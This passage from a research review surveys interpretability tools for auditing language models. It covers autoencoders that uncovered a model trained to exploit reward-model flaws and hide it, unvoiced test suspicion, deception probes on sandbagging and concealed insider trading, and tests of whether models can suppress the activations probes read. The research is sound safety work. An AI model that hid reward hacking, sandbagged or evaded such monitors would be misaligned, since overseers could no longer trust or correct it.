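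Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on text about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score replies during training. One of the many flaws the study described was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers also trained Haiku to exploit these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to discover that Haiku had learned about the flaws.

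With an NLA, the agent could succeed without seeing any of Haiku's training data, a result the researchers had not reliably observed with earlier tools. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, because it revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea behind them. The NLA did not help when the agent could search the data containing the fictional study but nothing from later training, because the agent found the study almost immediately.

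The NLA sometimes named the Oxford study, which never appeared in the text used to train the NLA. But both halves of the NLA began as copies of the audited model, so the name may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than from the activation. An auditor can use the information either way, though this possibility makes it weaker evidence about what that activation contained.

*Would this change your answer?* suggests that the tools do better in these audits because training a model to have a hidden trait can leave traces in its activations that don't come from the prompt. An auditor can then look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE's conversations, the cause is already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which of many visible details mattered. The answer a model would have given if its output had not been forced may be more like the secret word, because the transcript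 need not contain it.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so in the transcript. Using their NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced it. More realistic prompts lowered the NLA's measure of suspicion or left it unchanged, as expected. But someone reading a prompt can also often tell that it looks like a test, so these results do not show how much the activations add to what the prompt reveals.

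### Training models to predict the effects of edits

CHIVE's experiments were more useful as training data. The researchers showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B their own responses, asked whether a given edit would change the behaviour, and trained them on the measured answers. On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

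The training carried over to a different task. The models judged disputes from Reddit after the user had given an opinion, then said whether they would have answered differently without it. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of cases where it had not, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. The larger trained model still rarely answered yes, even when the opinion had changed its answer.

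A model predicted its own behaviour no better than another model with the same training predicted it, so this success is not evidence that the models read their own activations. A transcript and many examples of a model's past behaviour seem to be enough to make these predictions.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

The best-known test of whether a probe works beyond its training data is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B using simple material, such as instructions to be honest or deceptive and short roleplays. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test (sandbagging).

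The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still did not consider it a robust defence, partly because it sometimes reacted to deception as a topic when the model had no intent to deceive.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when deception is rare. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch about 97 of them and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

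Probes transferred less well in later tests on smaller models. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on roleplays with Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each of these datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception. The roleplay probe had learned a direction that partly reflected the roleplays.

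Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation and looked for a small set that would transfer better. When they chose directions using labelled examples from the new dataset, about 14 were enough to raise the sandbagging score to 0.832. A deployed monitor would not have those labels. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, the score rose only to 0.662.

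In other tests on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes did well on new examples from their training dataset but averaged close to chance on the other datasets. In all five models, probes trained on roleplays ranked honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. Flipping the scores would fix this, but only someone with labelled examples of sandbagging would know to do it. Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe reversed similarly after a long conversation.

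Yoo and Skapars found slightly positive transfer to sandbagging for Llama-3.1-8B, one of those five models, so the result may depend on details such as the layer. The small models in the reversed tests were also processing responses written by the 70B model. They were not producing the deception themselves, so their activations may have represented only the larger model's deceptive text.

Changing the topic while keeping the format is a much easier test. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model transferred perfectly from lies about one kind of fact to lies about another. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned it.

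Deception probes of this kind read the response in which the deception occurs, so they may depend on what Kortukov and colleagues call detection features and may be poor at forecasting deception. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal that appears when a model tries to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and this signal may have the same limitation.

### Changing an activation on request

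A probe could also fail if models learned to control the activations it reads. In *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, researchers asked 25 open models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as bread. Nearly all the models could strengthen the concept in their activations, and most could vary its strength on a scale from 1 to 4. None could confine the concept to a layer named in the instructions.

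When told not to think about the concept, most models kept it at the same level as with no instruction, but almost none pushed it lower. Larger models were not generally better at any of this, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score.

Probes detected nearly every case where a model had strengthened a concept but missed most cases where it was told to avoid the concept. The J-lens, activation oracles and NLAs showed the same pattern. The researchers call this evasion, but a low reading may be correct, because copying a sentence about a bus doesn't require thinking of bread. An instruction to avoid bread may also create a separate representation of something to avoid, which a probe for bread would miss.

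To hide something, a model would have to lower the reading while still acting on the information. Another test came closer to this. Its prompts told two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, and some also told them to suppress any sign of deception that a probe might detect. The models still sandbagged, and the instruction to suppress signs of deception did not lower the probe's score.

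That is encouraging, but the test covered only two models and one kind of deception. It also measured only what a model can do when asked. If developers penalised a model during training whenever a probe flagged it, this might change how the model represents deception without making it more honest.
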